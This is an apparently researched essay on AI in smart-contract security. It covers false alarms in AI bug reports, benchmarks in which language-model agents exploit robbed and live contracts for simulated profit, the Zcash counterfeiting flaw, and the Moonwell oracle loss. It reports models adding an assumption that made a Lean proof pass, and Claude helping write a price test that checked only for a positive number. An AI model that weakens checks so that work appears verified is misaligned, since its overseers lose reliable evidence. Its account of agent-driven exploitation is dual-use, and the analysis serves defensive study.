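Bug bounties give the best evidence on false alarms at scale, although most of it concerns ordinary software. Anyone can send a report, and AI has made writing one almost effortless. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports he received in 2025 were legitimate. Axios reported that he closed his bounty programme because he was receiving so many reports.

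In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that low-quality AI reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports that identified a confirmed vulnerability had risen to 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. The volume of reports was about double that of 2025, and nearly everyone submitting them was using AI. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but closing the bounty may also have driven away people who only wanted the money.

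HackerOne reported that submissions reached a record in March 2026, up 76% from a year earlier, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports its clients had to sort a year earlier, they therefore had 176. About 44 of these were exploitable, up from 25, and about 132 were not, up from 75.

Some of the extra reports are true but useless. Lee, a HackerOne vice-president, explains in *Navigating the AI Wave* that several researchers often run AI tools on the same public code and submit the same flaws. The company's chief executive says in Sprague (2026), *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, that people who use the same models also miss the same flaws. HackerOne makes its money from human bug hunters, but the argument is sound, and it also applies to the five agents in Cecuro's test.

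Not every programme saw the improvement that Stenberg did. In August, Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, reported that Apple had limited the number of open reports because unvalidated AI findings were filling its review queue. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, described a serious flaw lost among such findings. A cap shortens the queue, but it can also delay an honest researcher who has several real flaws to report.

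Companies have also begun to use AI to sort the reports. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an agent that costs about $2 per report and whose decisions match those of humans 85% of the time. That rate is less impressive if most reports are invalid, because on a platform where 25% are valid, a program that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time.

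### Scores that count false alarms

CTFBench, a benchmark by Igor Gulamov of the blockchain project ZeroPool, measures missed flaws and false alarms on separate sets of contracts. One set consists of small contracts, each with a single planted flaw, and the other of contracts believed to have none. Gulamov, in *CTFBench*, defines two scores:

- vulnerability detection rate = planted flaws found / planted flaws
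- overreporting index = false alarms in sound contracts / lines of sound code

The detection rate is ordinary recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds. An overreporting index of 0.01 means one false alarm per 100 lines, so a tool with that rate would raise 50 on a 5,000-line protocol. Unlike precision, the index doesn't depend on how many real flaws the code has. If the tool's detection rate were 60%, it would find 3 flaws in a protocol that had 5, for a precision of about 6%, and 30 in a protocol that had 50, for a precision of about 38%. The developer would have 50 false alarms to read in either case.

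DeepSeek R1, a language model, checks each report three times for the planted flaw and counts the false alarms, and the scores are averages over the three runs. Gulamov plots the detection rate against the overreporting index instead of combining them, because a client with a critical contract may accept more false alarms than a developer who wants a quick check. A tool that reports almost nothing would have an excellent overreporting index but a low detection rate.

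Dividing false alarms by lines of code can mislead if a tool tends to report about as many issues in a short contract as in a long one. Five false alarms in a 100-line contract give an index of 0.05, and five in a 5,000-line protocol give 0.001. Rates from small contracts may therefore overstate the rate on large ones. They could also understate it, because in a large project the safeguard that makes a warning false is often in another file. CTFBench also doesn't count false alarms in the contracts with a planted flaw.

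Nethermind's results show how much a recall score can leave out. Its tool, AuditAgent, found 80 of EVMbench's 120 flaws, or 67%. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this was after a validation stage had cut the number of findings from 3,230 to 798. Nethermind gives no precision figure, because EVMbench doesn't list every real flaw in the code. (It also labels the 798 as false positives in one caption, but the rest of its account treats them as all the findings that remained.)

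The published numbers give a rough minimum for precision. If each of the 80 detected flaws accounts for one finding, 10% of the 798 findings left after validation matched a known high-severity flaw. Before validation, recall was 74%, or about 89 flaws, and under 3% of findings matched one. True precision was probably higher in both cases, since some unmatched findings may have been real.

Validation reduced the average report from about 81 findings per repository to 20. In removing 2,432 findings, it also removed about nine high-severity flaws, or one for every 270 findings. If a finding takes 15 minutes to check, recovering each of those flaws would take about 68 hours. A protocol that holds hundreds of millions of dollars might be willing to pay for that work, but a small team would probably never finish reading 81 findings.

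For its own tests, Nethermind also records partial matches, where the tool identifies the right function and problem but not the consequences. It doesn't count these as hits, and counts any finding that matches nothing on the list as a false alarm. Each scheme has a different bias:

| Scheme | Treatment of findings that match no listed flaw | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | Ignores them | Noisy tools look as good as quiet ones |
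| Nethermind's own tests | Count them as false | Tools lose credit for real flaws missing from the list |
| CTFBench | Counts them as false in sound contracts, ignores them in flawed ones | Small contracts may not resemble real projects |

A more complete list of findings reduces the second bias. SCABench, an open-source benchmark to which Nethermind has contributed scoring software, includes all the findings from each contest instead of a selection. But Dedaub's agents found 16 serious bugs that its auditors had missed, and these would have counted as false alarms even against a complete list of human findings.

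The judge can also count a false alarm as a detection. Quantstamp, another audit firm, says some public scoring programs accept a finding that names the right type of flaw in the wrong place. Such a report can send a developer to a function that is sound.

### Cecuro's 92% and its choice of contracts

Two weeks before it published the 93 findings, Cecuro reported a much better result for its own product. *Specialized AI Detects 92% of Real-World DeFi Exploits Worth $97M* (2026) compares Cecuro's agent with a general coding agent on 90 contracts that attackers had exploited between October 2024 and early 2026. Cecuro's agent found the flaw in 92% of them and the general agent in 34%. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so Cecuro attributes the entire difference to its methods.

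All 90 contracts had a serious flaw, so the test measured only recall. The press release doesn't report how many other findings either agent made, or how the agents would have performed on sound contracts.

Cecuro also says that its agent's detections covered $96.8 million, against $7.5 million for the general agent. The attacks caused total losses of $228 million. If the figures are comparable, the seven or so flaws that Cecuro's agent missed accounted for about $131 million, more than half of the total. The "13x gap" in protected value must also depend heavily on a few large thefts, because Cecuro's agent detected flaws in fewer than three times as many contracts as the general agent did.

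Cecuro has published the contracts and the general agent but withheld its own agent, saying attackers could misuse it. Outsiders can therefore check the 34% figure but not the 92%. They also can't tell whether the company developed its methods with some of these well-known attacks in mind.

A substantial gap is still plausible. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* reports that in some runs the general agent used most of its budget on a peripheral contract and never reached the flawed function. It also tended to stop after a few findings. A scaffold that makes an agent cover all the code should correct both problems, and added structure also helped Heimdallr and Dedaub's best pipeline.

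Cecuro benefits commercially from the comparison. In a later press release, it says it runs roughly 180 agents for about eight hours per audit and sells reports from $799. It also claims a score of 91.45% on EVMbench.

### Precision in other audits and contests

Several other groups have published the share of an AI tool's findings that were valid:

| Tool | Code reviewed | Valid findings | Who judged them |
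|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Three live contests | 0 of 93 | Cecuro, a competitor |
| AI tools at SRLabs, 2025 | The firm's own audits | About 20% | The firm's auditors |
| SPECA's agent | A contest on Ethereum's client software | 17 of 54 (31%) | The contest's organisers |
| Krait | 50 past contests | About 49% | Its maker, Zealynx |
| Wake Arena | Code of the blockchain project LUKSO | 8 of 10 | Its maker, Ackee, and LUKSO |

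The differences come partly from the code and the judges, as well as from the tools. *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025), from the German security firm SRLabs, describes AI as an assistant whose findings all need human review, so the firm can tolerate many false alarms. Ackee's *Wake Arena* describes an audit for a client that was helping to develop the tool.

Krait also made ten valid findings and raised no false alarms in its latest five contests. But those ten were only 15.2% of the known high- and medium-severity flaws, so it missed about 56. Every candidate has to pass eight checks before Krait reports it, and these evidently discard or hold back many real flaws too. With only ten findings, the true precision could also be as low as 72%, by the Wilson interval.

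The closest figure for the models of late 2026 is Dedaub's average of between five and six confirmed findings in an agent's top ten. This is much better than none out of 93, but the top ten should be the agent's most credible findings.

SPECA is the only one of these tests in which independent contest organisers decided which reports were valid. The agent turned Ethereum's written specification into a checklist and applied it to several programs that implement the same rules. None of its 17 valid findings was of high or medium severity. *SPECA* found that 21 of the 37 rejected reports relied on assumptions about trust or scope that contradicted the contest's rules. For example, a report might describe what a dishonest administrator could do when the rules say to assume that administrators are honest. Whoever commissions an audit could prevent some of these false alarms by telling the agent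 beforehand whom the system trusts.

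## Flaws that models found in deployed and previously reviewed code

Most of these false alarms came from agents that only had to write a report, which someone else then had to check. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published stricter tests, which counted a flaw only after an agent had taken money from the contract on a private copy of its blockchain. They tested agents on contracts that attackers had already robbed, then on live contracts with no known flaws. In 2026, a researcher used a newer model to examine code that specialists had studied for years and found a flaw so serious that developers shut down part of a cryptocurrency for a day.

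### Contracts that attackers had already robbed

Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. It leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

The models may have read about many of those thefts in training, so the researchers repeated the count using only thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. They put that date at 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March for the others. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 remaining contracts (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the agents had exploited only 2%. In every case the scaffold directed the agent to the vulnerable contract, so it didn't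 have to search for one.

Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure success in dollars, because two agents can exploit the same flaw for very different amounts. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking more of the places that the flaw affected. But two flaws account for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the finding that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months depends heavily on which models could exploit those two. The rise in the success rate is stronger evidence of improvement.

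Among 48 contracts exploited in 2025, the researchers found almost no correlation between the complexity of the code and the amount stolen. The amount depended instead on how much money the contract held at the time. Because a fairly simple mistake can lead to a large loss, the agents' weakness on subtle bugs doesn't limit them to small thefts.

### A scan of 2,849 live contracts

On 3 October 2025, the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts not known to have been exploited. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain in the previous six months and kept actively traded tokens with published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849 contracts. Because the $1,000 threshold is so low, the set probably contains many small new tokens and few audited protocols.

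Each agent made one attempt per contract, and both found the same two flaws. In one contract, the developers had left the read-only keyword off a function for estimating a customer's reward, so calling it changed the customer's balance. The flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the scan and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. The other contract, a service for launching tokens, failed to check who was entitled to certain fees.

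GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two models to run. Its results work out as follows:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole scan | 2,849 runs at about $1.22 | $3,476 |
| Cost per flaw found | $3,476 / 2 | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per flaw | $3,694 / 2 | $1,847 |
| Net profit per flaw | $1,847 − $1,738 | $109 |

The scan made $218, a return of about 6%. If the agent had missed the larger flaw, it would have lost about $2,300. The experiment shows that an agent can find and exploit unknown flaws in live code, but two finds are too few to establish whether doing so is profitable. If such flaws turn up at random, the true average could be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per scan of this size (the 95% Poisson interval). At an average of $1,847 each, they would bring in between about $450 and $13,300 for $3,476 of spending.

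The costs cover only the use of the model, not the researchers' work or the risk that someone else takes the money first. The agent also started with a million of the chain's native coins, which a real attacker would have to borrow if the attack needed them. However, nearly all of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could save money by skipping unpromising ones.

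Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same proportion, it would be about $1,040, and the net profit per flaw would rise from $109 to about $1,330. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the researchers measured the fall on successful attacks, and failed ones accounted for almost all of the scan's cost.

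Developers can check their own code for much less than attackers spend to find a flaw. One run on one contract costs $1.22, and the developer doesn't have to pay for 1,400 fruitless searches of other contracts. Honest outsiders are in the worst position, because they pay as much for scanning as a thief does but earn only what the contract's owner chooses to pay. Under a hypothetical bounty of 10% of the money at risk, each of the two flaws would have earned an outsider about $185 but cost $1,738 to find.

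Nobody offered a bounty. The developers of the first contract didn't answer the researchers' messages, and an anonymous friendly hacker rescued the funds while the researchers were still arranging their own rescue. The researchers found no way to reach the second contract's developer. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw, an attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

### What a simulated profit proves

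Requiring a profit removes most false alarms because the private copy runs the contract's actual code. An agent that has misread the code may write a convincing report, as Cecuro's five agents did about the borrow cap, but its attack will fail or earn nothing. A few false alarms can still get through. An attack may need more capital than anyone could raise, or it may earn enough from a price difference between exchanges to pass the researchers' threshold.

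The lack of a successful attack on the other 2,847 contracts is only weak evidence that they are safe. Each agent had only one attempt, of at most an hour. On the recent part of the benchmark, where every contract had a flaw that someone had profited from, three models with eight attempts each failed on 15 of 34 contracts. If the agents caught half of the profitable flaws in the live contracts, they missed about two, and with a single attempt they may well have caught fewer than half.

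It also isn't reassuring that the two agents found the same two flaws, because both could have caught the easy ones and missed the hard ones. The capture-recapture estimate that ecologists use would still give 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 flaws in total, leaving none to find.

A profit test also measures a flaw's value only at the time of the test. The first flaw had been worth more than seven times as much in June as it was in October, and a contract that holds too little to be worth attacking today may hold a great deal next month. The test also misses flaws that only an administrator could abuse and flaws that only freeze customers' money, because neither kind would earn an outside attacker anything. For the same reasons, the 110 failed attacks by BlockSec's researchers and their colleagues didn't show that the contracts were safe, and thieves had in fact already exploited them.

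### The counterfeiting flaw in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Hidden coins are held in "shielded pools", and a user who spends one attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the transaction obeys the rules without revealing its details. The equations that the proof must satisfy are called a circuit. Orchard, then the newest pool, opened in May 2022. Its circuit is part of the blockchain's software, not a smart contract, but reviewers face a similar task because the code is public, protects money and is hard to change.

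On 29 May 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby found that the Orchard circuit lacked a necessary check. The Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers fixed the flaw, explained in *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* that the circuit checked that a value stayed the same throughout a repeated calculation, but not that it was the right value to begin with.

Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that an attacker could have used the flaw to create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. They published their account for Shielded Labs, which had hired Hornby. The flaw's entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, rates it critical, with a severity of 9.3 (*CVE-2026-54496*, 2026). The currency's price fell 31% after the announcement, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing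 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*.

ZODL reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and described the total supply as safe. Wilcox and colleagues also think exploitation unlikely, but say that cryptography alone cannot rule it out because the pool is private. The total supply could be safe even if someone had exploited the flaw, because an accounting rule called the turnstile stops more coins from leaving a pool than have entered it. Suppose that honest users had deposited 3 million coins and a thief had counterfeited 1 million. Only 3 million could come out, so the supply outside the pool would stay correct. But if the thief withdrew first, honest users could never withdraw 1 million of their coins.

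The only way to find out is for people to withdraw their coins. A later upgrade, Ironwood, opened a new pool with the corrected circuit, and users were asked to move their coins there. Galaxy, a digital-asset company, reported that at the end of July about 410,000 coins were in the new pool and 3.29 million were still in Orchard, so most of the withdrawals needed to answer the question had yet to happen.

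### What Hornby and the model each did

Shielded Labs hired Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws in Zcash. He had worked as a security engineer at the Electric Coin Company and knew the system well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and he found the flaw the next day.

According to Wilcox and colleagues, Hornby supplied a custom scaffold and prompts and used the model in "a highly targeted review" of the Orchard circuit. They credit him with the discovery. He then wrote a working demonstration "with the help of Opus 4.8" and ran it on a private test network, where it produced counterfeit coins. The model therefore assisted a specialist who decided where to look and confirmed the result.

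They don't say who first noticed the missing check, and they refer readers to Hornby's work log for details. The model may have pointed it out when he gave it the circuit, or it may have helped him confirm a suspicion he already had. ZODL also credits Hornby. Its engineers mention that new AI tools were released the day before, but they don't name a model or say that one played a part. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* (2026) adds that Zcash has not independently verified what the AI did. Hornby had been working on Zcash for weeks, so the timing makes it likely that the new model helped a good deal, but it isn't evidence that Opus 4.8 would have found the flaw for a user without his knowledge.

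Three ZODL engineers confirmed the flaw within hours of receiving the report. They worried that a direct repair would reveal the flaw to attackers, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. They therefore persuaded the network's operators to disable Orchard completely on the night of 1 June. The first attempt failed, and the engineers had to produce a second patch that night. They restored Orchard with a corrected circuit about a day later.

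Wilcox and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that nobody found the flaw before Hornby. One is that it had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers for years. Another is that his tools were available only to defenders, which is hard to reconcile with the model's release the day before. The first reason is good evidence about the years before 2026, but weaker evidence about the last few months before his discovery, when attackers could also have used models to make up for expertise they lacked.

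### Other reviews of the same code

BlockSec reports that the flaw had gone undetected through multiple audits over four years. Least Authority, a security company, finished another AI-assisted audit on the day Hornby discovered the flaw. It had spent seven weeks on five Zcash code repositories, including Orchard and the halo2 library where the flaw was. Its auditors used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 and confirmed 47 issues, rating six of them high and none critical. Their summary doesn't mention the Orchard flaw.

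If the audit did miss it, the reason may be that Opus 4.8 was a better model than Opus 4.7, but the two reviews also differed in almost everything else. Least Authority points out that it had no chance to use Opus 4.8, which came out a day before the project ended. Hornby concentrated on one circuit, while Least Authority's agents covered five repositories and began with broad searches of each. The company lists a narrower scope and more varied prompts among the changes it would make. Nobody has published a run of both models on the Orchard circuit with the same scaffold and prompts, which would help to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the person and the method.

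During the audit, the agents collected possible flaws for two to three weeks. People then spent three weeks sorting them, rejecting a significant number as duplicates or false alarms, and writing the reports.

Mathematical proofs had also missed the flaw, apparently because they addressed a slightly different question. By early May 2026, oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* had described a series of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One theorem established that the prescribed steps for the kind of multiplication used in the flawed part of the circuit give the right answer. The flaw was that the real circuit didn't force a dishonest user to apply those steps to the right value. Certora's proofs about Balancer had a similar weakness.

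*Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports a week-long review of the corrected code by two zkSecurity consultants. They found nothing that threatened the deployed system. The most serious of their four findings, rated medium severity, was a function that is unsafe when given an empty message, which Orchard never does. The firm's AI scanner flagged this finding and one of the two low-severity ones.

The consultants also produced a Lean proof covering the whole of Orchard's main circuit. They describe it as strong evidence, but acknowledge that they translated the circuit into Lean by hand with the help of language models, and that no program checks that the translation matches the real code. The empty-message flaw should have made part of the proof impossible. The models that wrote the translation made the proof succeed by adding an assumption that messages are never empty. This assumption was harmless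 because it holds wherever Orchard uses the function, but a similar one elsewhere could leave a serious flaw undetected even though the proof is valid.

Proofs of this kind used to be too slow and expensive for most projects. Zcash's developers say that AI has cut the work from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). That makes it more important to check what a proof assumes. zkSecurity notes elsewhere that reviewing proofs as an attacker would is still very new.

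### Tools that agents built for the Miden review

Trail of Bits used agents differently in its review of Miden, a system that runs programs and produces zero-knowledge proofs that they ran correctly. The review included a library of cryptographic code written in Miden's own low-level language, which had almost no software tools. The code wasn't finished when the client approached the firm in late 2025, so the auditors had six months to prepare. According to Dahlgren, they spent that time having agents build the tools they wished they had.

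Within a few days Claude built a working prototype of an extension for the auditors' code editor that let them jump between related parts of the code and see what each instruction did. The largest project was a decompiler, a program that turns low-level code back into more readable code. Claude planned and wrote it, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed the changes. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random sample of procedures and compared the results with the originals. Every error they found became a permanent test. The auditors restricted the decompiler to a part of the language that it could translate correctly, because a wrong translation would mislead anyone who relied on it.

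Agents also built a static analyser and a Lean model of the Miden machine. The tools exposed security problems, including an unvalidated input that could have let a dishonest user forge signatures and steal customers' funds. The Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about a large part of the library.

This use of AI avoids some of the problems caused by false alarms. A static analyser produces the same result each time it runs on the same code, and its developers can test it before the audit begins, so a mistake the model makes in building it is easier to catch than a mistake in a one-off report. The auditors must know which tools to ask for, and in this case they had to know half a year before the review. Trail of Bits had no second team working without the tools, so it is unclear how many of the flaws its auditors would have found anyway.

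### One flaw or all of them

GPT-5 exploited two of the 2,849 live contracts, which was enough to cover its costs. The same record would not be enough for an auditor, who has to deal with every serious flaw in a client's code, while an attacker can choose the target and stop after one success.

Take an invented protocol with five serious flaws, and an agent that has an independent 50% chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is

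1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

and the chance that it finds all five is

0.5⁵ = 3%.

The same agent would therefore be very useful to an attacker but would almost always leave an auditor with work to do. This is one reason benchmark scores near 50% can be both alarming and disappointing.

The calculation leaves out the developers' advantage of going first. If they run the agent before launch and fix what it finds, an average of 2.5 flaws remain. An attacker who then runs the same agent will probably find few of those, since copies of a model tend to miss the same flaws. The advantage lasts until a better model appears. If the new model finds 75% of the original flaws, including all those the old one found, it will find half of the remaining 2.5 in the unchanged code.

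Real attackers also face constraints, since they need a profitable flaw and must exploit it before someone else repairs the code or takes the money. An auditor can report a flaw without exploiting it, and can ask the developers what they intended. These advantages matter most before launch, when developers can fix a flaw just by editing the code. After launch, a fix may require the consent of a whole network, as in Zcash, or be impossible.

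### Measured losses and the part played by AI

Immunefi, a bug-bounty platform, and TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, have linked AI to a rise in attacks and to a shorter useful life for audits. Both sell services that become more attractive if this is true. Some parts of the claim are also easy to measure, while others are very difficult to establish.

Anyone can count thefts and estimate the sums involved, because the payments are public. But a transaction doesn't record whether the attacker found the flaw with a model, with a conventional tool or by reading the code. For example, an agent had found the flaw in the token-launching service four days before the theft, so a model could certainly have helped the thief, but Xiao and colleagues say only that the attacker acted independently. Better evidence of AI's role would be a model company's records, a confession or files from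 a seized computer.

Losses can rise even if attackers are no more skilful, because contracts hold more money or coin prices are higher. A single theft the size of Balancer's can also outweigh thousands of small ones. The number of attacks is a better guide to attackers' skill than the total stolen, but that count also rises when there are more contracts or more people looking for thefts to report.

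Xiao and colleagues expect the time between deployment and attack to shrink as models get cheaper. In their data for 2025, one contract lost $9.6 million within about two and a half hours of deployment. This interval would be worth measuring, although a short one doesn't prove that an attacker used AI. A run of thefts from old, unchanged contracts shortly after the release of a new model would be a clearer sign of AI use, especially if the same model could find the flaws on its own in a test.

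The evidence about the useful life of audits is stronger, though it comes from defenders. The agents in Dedaub's study found more of the auditors' bugs in the autumn than in June, in code that hadn't changed. In Zcash, a specialist who was looking for flaws found one that experts had missed for four years, one day after a new model was released. An audit records what certain people could find with the tools of the time, so it becomes less reassuring as the tools improve. None of these cases shows how fast that happens, so they don't support a fixed expiry date for audits.

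### Repeating an audit when a new model appears

Least Authority recommends continuous AI-assisted review, particularly after major upgrades and new model releases. At $1.22 an attempt, a developer could run a model on one contract 100 times for $122. The staff time needed to read the results probably costs much more, since the company spent three weeks on sorting and writing.

Good records reduce the time people spend reviewing findings. Least Authority's agents added every possible flaw to a shared table, and the scaffold stopped them from reporting the same one twice. A later audit could start from that table, so that people would only have to read the new entries. But if someone had wrongly rejected a real flaw, later audits might miss it too. When Trail of Bits found Balancer's rounding error in 2021, the auditors couldn't tell whether it was exploitable, and a newer model might have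 been able to settle the question. It would make sense to have each new model re-examine the doubtful entries as well as the code.

Some developers cannot act on the results. A developer who can still change a contract can repair it, and one who can only pause it can at least give customers time to withdraw. If the developer can do neither, a public warning may help thieves as much as customers. If the developer is anonymous and has moved on, as with the token-launching service, someone who wants to report a flaw may have nobody to contact.

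## Moonwell: a pricing error that AI and human reviewers both passed

Even developers who can change a contract may not be able to do it quickly. On 15 February 2026, the lending protocol Moonwell began using a price for one of its assets that was almost 2,000 times too low, and its own rules delayed any correction for five days. Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write the faulty change. GitHub's AI reviewer had commented on it, a person had approved it, and Moonwell's token holders had voted for it.

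### How a missing factor changed the price

Moonwell's customers deposit one asset as collateral and borrow another. A contract can't look up market prices, so it relies on a price oracle, a service that delivers outside data to the blockchain. If the oracle's price for the collateral falls so far that the collateral no longer safely covers a loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral of the same value plus a small reward. This is called liquidation, and bots carry out most of it.

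The asset was cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase that represents coins of ETH, Ethereum's currency, earning rewards for helping to run the network. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH by February. Its price in dollars is

cbETH price = cbETH/ETH rate × ETH price in dollars

With ETH at about $1,964, cbETH was worth 1.12 × $1,964, or about $2,200. Moonwell's new configuration left out the ETH price and treated 1.12 as a price in dollars. Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, confirms that the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate".

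### Liquidations and bad debt

The faulty setting was part of MIP-X43, a governance proposal to install new oracle contracts from the data provider Chainlink in many of Moonwell's markets. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, bots began liquidating customers in the same block of transactions that put the proposal into effect.

Suppose a customer had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,500. Moonwell now valued the collateral at $1.12, so a bot could repay about $1 of the loan and take the whole cbETH, for a gain of about $2,199. The customer lost $2,200 of collateral but kept the borrowed $1,500. They had little reason to repay the remaining $1,499, which was now bad debt (a loan with no collateral behind it).

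Bots took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. Some users also exploited the error by depositing a little collateral and borrowing cbETH as if it were worth $1.12. The bad debt came to $1.78 million across 11 assets, including $1.03 million in cbETH. Rekt describes the users who borrowed cbETH as the smaller group, but they probably caused more than half of the bad debt, because customers who had put up cbETH as collateral would usually have borrowed something else.

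The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) describes a plan to compensate 181 borrowers for $2.68 million in losses. If token holders agreed, the borrowers would receive $310,000 at once and the rest from Moonwell's revenue over up to 12 months. The $2.68 million overlaps with the bad debt. The plan calculates losses as the value of the seized cbETH minus the debt the bots repaid, so the loss in the example would be about $2,199, although the customer still had the borrowed $1,500. The $2.68 million also exceeds the value of 1,096 cbETH, perhaps because it covers liquidations up to 18 February and the earlier count does not.

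### Why the repair took five days

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the error within four minutes and cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to almost zero. That stopped new loans, but the liquidations continued. Correcting the price required a vote and a timelock, a mandatory delay before an approved change takes effect. Together they took five days, and according to the post-mortem, Moonwell could not bypass them.

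Timelocks give users time to withdraw before a change they dislike takes effect, and they stop someone who has gained control of the votes from emptying the protocol immediately. However, they delay legitimate fixes just as much. A protocol can reduce this problem by letting a trusted group pause liquidations but not set prices. If prices really are falling during a pause, though, loans that nobody can liquidate may turn into bad debt.

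### The checks before launch

A core contributor submitted the change as pull request 578, a set of proposed edits that others can inspect before the developers adopt it. A note named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Rekt lists what Claude contributed: better validation of a number, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import and a test that the price was above zero. The list doesn't include the cbETH setting. Claude therefore worked on the change and did not flag the error, but it isn't clear that Claude wrote the faulty setting, although Rekt concludes that "The AI made the error."

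GitHub's Copilot then reviewed all four changed files and made four comments, none about the missing factor. It could have detected that the cbETH feed gave a rate in ETH where the protocol needed a price in dollars, if the feed's name or the surrounding code made this clear.

A person also approved the code, but how closely they read it is unknown. Protos reports that observers pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed over 1,000 commits (saved sets of edits) in one week. Many may have been trivial, and the number doesn't show how much time anyone spent on this change.

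The developers had written tests, but the price test that Claude had helped with required only a number above zero, and 1.12 passes. A better test would run the proposal on a private copy of the blockchain and compare each asset's price before and after. The price of cbETH would have fallen by

1 − 1.12 / 2,200 = 99.95%

so almost any limit would have caught it. Whoever wrote such a test would not have needed to know the correct formula, only that a change of oracle shouldn't move the price much.

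No audit firm appears to have published a review of the February change. Halborn's audit of earlier Moonwell code, *Contracts V2 Updates*, lists in its scope two oracle contracts and several files that appear, from their names, to be scripts for governance proposals, so Moonwell had probably sent such scripts to auditors before. Halborn excluded features added after the fixes it checked, so its audit did not cover the new configuration. An audit of the oracle contracts alone might have missed the error, because a contract can work as designed and still receive data from the wrong feed.

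The last check was the governance vote, which passed with 99.1% of votes in favour. Voters could also have run the proposal on a private copy, but few would have had the skill or a reason to suspect a routine upgrade. If MIP-X43 went through the usual vote and timelock, the faulty setting was public for days before it took effect.

### Whether Claude was to blame

Two days after the loss, the smart contract auditor Pashov posted that Claude had written the vulnerable code and asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" Solidity (ForkLog, 2026). Vibe coding means letting a model write a program without studying the result closely. Pashov soon added that a person, and possibly an auditor, reviews what the model writes. He later said that even a senior developer could have made the mistake, and he criticised Moonwell's testing, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending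 protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

His later view fits the evidence better. Nothing published shows who wrote the faulty setting, and leaving out a conversion is an ordinary human mistake. Claude still bears some responsibility because it worked on the price test and left it checking only whether the number was positive. Patrick Collins of the audit firm Cyfrin warned after the loss that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good". That may have happened here, because most of Claude's known edits made the code look more careful, but the reviewers haven't said what persuaded them.

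Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who also blamed the lack of a test that checked whether prices were plausible, gave the same pull request to Claude after the loss. He told it that one oracle address was wrong and was distorting the ETH rate, and asked which one and why. Rekt doesn't report the answer, but even a correct one would be weak evidence of how Claude performs in ordinary reviews, where nobody tells the reviewer that there is an error or what effect it has. A fairer test would mix this pull request with sound ones and ask a neutral question about each.

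One loss can't show whether AI-assisted code contains more errors than other code. AI can increase losses without making any single change worse. If a developer who used to make 10 changes a week now makes 30 with the same error rate, the number of errors triples, and reviewers have a third as much time for each change. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, classifies the case as an AI incident, although it states that a human developer could have made the same error. Totals based on such entries will include losses that might have happened without AI.

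### Moonwell's other pricing failures

Moonwell had already lost money twice to bad prices, and it did so again in August. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, lists all four cases:

| Date | What went wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | The oracle undervalued three tokens during a market crash | $1.7 million of bad debt |
| 4 November 2025 | The oracle hugely overvalued wrsETH, another token based on ETH | $3.7 million of bad debt |
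| 15 February 2026 | The oracle valued cbETH at $1.12 | $1.8 million of bad debt |
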